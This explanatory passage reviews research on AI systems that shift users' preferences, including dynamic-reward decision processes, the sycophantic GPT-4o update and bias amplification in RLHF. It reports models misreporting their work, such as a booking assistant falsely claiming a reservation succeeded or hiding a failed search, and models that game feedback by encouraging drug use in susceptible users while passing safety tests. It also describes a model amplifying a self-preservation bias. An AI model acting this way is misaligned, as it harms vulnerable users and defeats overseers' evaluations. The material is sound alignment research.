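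Low regret also stops being a sign of success. Suppose the assistant gives only brief answers to the user with weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity, and each answer shifts 0.001 of weight from accuracy to brevity until the weights reach (0.5, 1.0). After 250 rounds, brief answers are better for this user. The assistant's dynamic regret totals about 63 however long it runs, because the benchmark uses the user's weights at each moment, including those the assistant produced.

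Comparing whole histories instead can make things worse. If brief answers eventually raised the user's weight on brevity to 2, always giving them would earn 2 per round in the long run, while giving accurate answers to a user whose preferences never changed would earn 1. Leaving the user's preferences alone would then be a mistake as measured by total reward.

### Decision processes with changing rewards

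The standard model of a system that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process consists of

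⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S contains the states, A the actions and Θ the possible values of θ. Here θ covers anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function

T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of each next state and each next θ, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and two of them may score the same action differently.

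In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and scores it −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If the system does nothing for a round, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Over H rounds, always showing the material then earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

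which is positive from the third round on. A system that maximises Bob's reported reward will therefore convert him and keep him converted.

Bob's original preferences favour never showing the material, and his later ones favour always showing it. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have. More data can't remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the system knows all the reward functions and transition probabilities exactly.

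They define influence relative to an inaction policy, which always does nothing. A policy influences a person's preferences if it changes the probabilities of the paths θ can take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person's preferences.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each of them either permits unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful:

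| Objective | Preferences that score each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores objections from before the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving preferences and can still cause influence |
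| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they evolve | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and it can still cause influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

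Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to increase clicks over time roughly maximise real-time reward. Standard RLHF is closer to maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or hidden mistake has already affected their judgement. In Bob's case, final reward favours conversion even in a single round, because the converted Bob approves of it afterwards.

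Using initial preferences does not remove the incentive to influence preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will work to keep him one. Retraining may not help, because Bob will ask for the same thing again. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 per round as measured by his new preferences.

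Shortening the system's planning horizon, the period over which it plans, rules out influence that takes many steps or whose benefits come too late to make it worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of processes with two reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause a change if the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could be without one. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

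ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy π only if

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of inaction under R_θ, for every reachable θ,

and then picks a policy that no other allowed policy improves on for one θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. Bob's original self loses 100 whenever he sees the material, so the only policy left is to do nothing.

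### Learning to win thumbs-up votes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to exploit such incentives. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy:** users say they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and reward encouragement.
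- **Booking:** the assistant's attempt to make a booking fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and rate the assistant more highly if they try it and enjoy it.
- **Politics:** users reveal their opinions through their questions and reward agreement.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They trained the assistant on these with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

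Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds. The therapy assistant told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take a small dose before an important evening. The booking assistant falsely told users that their reservations had succeeded. The advice assistant left out the dangers of harmful actions, which made users much more likely to take those actions. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

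In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from notes about their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

Training favours such targeting because it raises average approval. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among susceptible users and lowers it from 90% to 40% among the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone lowers average approval by 48 percentage points, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 1 point. A system that maximises approval will target the susceptible users if it can identify them, even though the gain is small.

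In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues reported follow-up tests in which half the users were susceptible. The assistant could also learn to target these users based on arbitrary traits, slight differences in their first messages, or what they wrote later in the conversation. They were sometimes slightly harder to identify than when the notes described them as gullible.

### Why the safeguards failed

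The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Lower scores are better:

| Assistant | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in giving feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on votes | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
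| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

By these measures, the assistant that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original, and the one trained with safety data looked much better. The tests didn't resemble conversations with susceptible users, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour.

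Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried general instructions, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

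In the booking setting, filtering made the deception subtler. A user wanted a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The assistant trained without the filter claimed to have found a pass for $50. The assistant trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film first, without mentioning that its search had failed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole because each safeguard leaves the incentive to manipulate in place, so the manipulation returns in another form.

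The experiments show that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in feedback without an attacker's help, but they don't show how common such effects are among real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They considered an equivalent experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, but it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

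### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

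Checking the update against users' approval couldn't reveal the problem, because the training had increased that approval. It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the votes, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode shows that many users approved of answers that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them, but not that their preferences changed.

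OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this change could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as making users more dependent on the assistant's approval.

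### The steering term in iterative RLHF

Online RLHF, also called iterative RLHF, retrains the reward model in each round, partly to correct its mistakes about the latest answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this can fail even when the feedback is honest. They treat the process as a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. The language model moves first by choosing its parameters p, which determine the answers people judge. The reward model then chooses the parameters w*(p) that best fit those judgements. If J(p, w) is the expected reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the leader's full objective is

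F(p) = J(p, w*(p)).

By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

dF/dp = ∂J/∂p + (∂J/∂w)(dw*/dp).

The first part is the ordinary training signal, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the steering term, which standard training leaves out. It measures how a change in the answers will change the reward model, and therefore the scores of future answers.

A small example shows what difference this makes. Suppose the quality of an answer of length a is a − a²/2, which is highest at length 1, but the reward model can only represent quality as wa. After retraining on answers of length a, w is 1 − a/2, which gives those answers exactly the right score. There is also a penalty of 0.05a² on length. The gradient is then

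(1 − a/2 − 0.1a) − a/2,

where the bracket is the ordinary signal and the final −a/2 is the steering term. With small updates and repeated retraining, standard training settles where the bracket is zero, at length 1.67 and quality 0.28. With the steering term, training settles at length 0.91 and quality 0.50, almost the maximum.

Retraining doesn't correct the first result, because the reward model makes no error on the answers it is trained on. It is wrong about which changes would improve them, since w is still positive and longer answers still score higher. Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when the language model exploits such errors and retraining on the results reinforces them. In their simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Larger reward models could do much better without any correction.

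Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the steering term to the score of each answer. Calculating it exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. A simpler version for ratings uses

−(estimated reward − true reward) × ‖gradient of the estimated reward with respect to w‖²,

which lowers the score of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. This requires knowing the true reward, so a third version uses the change in the reward model's score since its last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it.

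Gauthier and colleagues tested the last two versions, adapted to comparisons, on Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, while a second language model supplied the preferences. Another model then judged the results on 817 questions about common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
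| With true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| With score changes, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The version that used the true preferences did clearly better, but developers wouldn't normally have those preferences for every candidate answer. The practical version had a much smaller advantage, with a win rate of only 52.5% if ties count as half. The theory assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

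More importantly, the correction assumes that people's judgements are a sound target. In the length example, a language model that takes steering into account maximises the quality people report, minus the penalty, so if long answers impressed people without being better, it would still write them. Allowing for the effect on future feedback can correct a reward model's errors, but it can also make a system better at exploiting people's errors. The experiments didn't test this, because the model that supplied the preferences never changed.

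### Good answers that carry a bias

A language model also determines which comparisons people can make, because it writes the answers. Suppose users give quality a weight of 1 and mentions of a certain brand a weight of 0, but the model mentions the brand only in its good answers. The features of the two answers in each pair then differ by (1, 1), and the votes depend only on the sum of the two weights, so (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights, as in RCDB, would assign equal weights and so reward the brand as much as quality. Limiting the influence of false votes doesn't help, because the users vote honestly.

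In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed that language models can shape the feedback they learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. In a survey of human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

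The reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs whose content was otherwise similar, although GPT-4.1 itself chose the answer without it in 79% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning on the reward model, or DPO on the comparisons, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Selecting the highest-reward answer from 16 that the model wrote instead raised the share from 20% to 60%.

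Hahm and colleagues found the same amplification for nine other biases, including sexism, militarism, promotion of Tesla or Nike, and self-preservation. It also occurred without a trigger phrase, and when biased answers were only slightly better than unbiased ones. When the two were equally good, the bias didn't grow.

Two further tests separated the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the model that wrote them. Reward models from other developers preferred answers without "AI" in matched pairs, but still selected biased answers because those were the better ones available. Training ordinary models, which had no link between bias and quality, on the biased comparisons raised the share of biased answers from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B.

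The defences that reduced the bias also held back quality. Three of them were reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. With WARM, the bias reached 100%, and answers beat the original model's more than 90% of the time. With InfoRM and RRM, the bias reached only 59% and 67%, but answers won only 64% and 70% of the time. Repeated retraining substantially reduced the bias by the fifth round, because both answers in most new pairs were by then biased, so the votes no longer favoured bias. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

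The researchers also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt formed two separate groups with different rewards, but this method had a false positive rate of 56%. They had deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. The brand example suggests that developers could address the problem directly by asking people about good answers without the bias and poor answers with it, but they can do this only for biases they already suspect.

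### People who are still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change while θ stays the same, because the person is still discovering what they like. Someone new to cinema may try many kinds of film before settling on thrillers, and a system that expects drift could mistake this for a change of taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that tries to infer the true rewards from such a person's choices.

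In their first model, the person's average regret tends to zero. The system can then predict that the best option for the person is whatever they chose last. If the person's regret after T choices is at most f(T), the regret of these predictions is at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T, this bound is 101 after 10,000 choices.

However, no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values each option. Someone who now watches only thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them, and would behave the same either way. In the worst case, the total error in the estimated rewards therefore grows in proportion to T. This matters if thrillers become unavailable, since the system's estimates won't be a reliable guide to what to offer instead.

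In their second model, the person still chooses every option some of the time, with probabilities proportional to e^(βr), where r is the person's current estimate of the option's reward and β measures how consistently they choose the better option. These estimates gradually approach the true rewards, so the system can infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option. With two options and β = 1, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so someone who chooses thrillers 62% of the time values them about 0.5 more than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an error guarantee for this method.

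Both models assume that the system only observes the person's choices. A real recommender also selects the options offered to the person. If it stops suggesting comedies after a few early rejections, the person may never find out that they like comedies, and their later choices will seem to confirm the recommender's estimate.

### Which influence is legitimate

People often want a system to change their views, so avoiding all influence would be a poor solution. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a user that brief answers about medicines often omit dangerous interactions, and the user then gives more weight to accuracy. The assistant has changed θ by informing the user.

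Carroll and colleagues note that the same rewards and transition probabilities can describe both manipulation and influence that seems desirable. For example, Bob's conspiracy theories could instead be physiotherapy exercises that a patient dreads at first, values once the routine is established, and dreads again after a break. The scores would still be −100 before and +100 afterwards, so a rule that uses only these numbers must either allow both changes or forbid both.

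A criterion therefore needs more information, starting with how preferences would have changed without the system. A company could estimate this by withholding the system from a random group of people. If the average weight on brevity rises by 0.3 among users and by 0.1 in the other group, the system probably caused 0.2 of the rise. This comparison estimates how much the system influenced preferences, but not whether that influence was legitimate.

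The criterion could also depend on which changes people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions score changes from one θ to another. The patient may dislike the exercises but want to come to value them, whereas Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Requiring a person's approval beforehand would allow the patient's change and forbid Bob's. It would also forbid some good changes, such as persuading someone with evidence they would rather not hear.

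People may also approve of a change because the system has misled them, so the criterion has to cover how the system produced the change. Checking that each statement is true isn't enough. The booking assistant was right that subtitles can be tiring, but it said so instead of reporting that its search had failed. A better test is whether it would have given the same advice if the search had succeeded.
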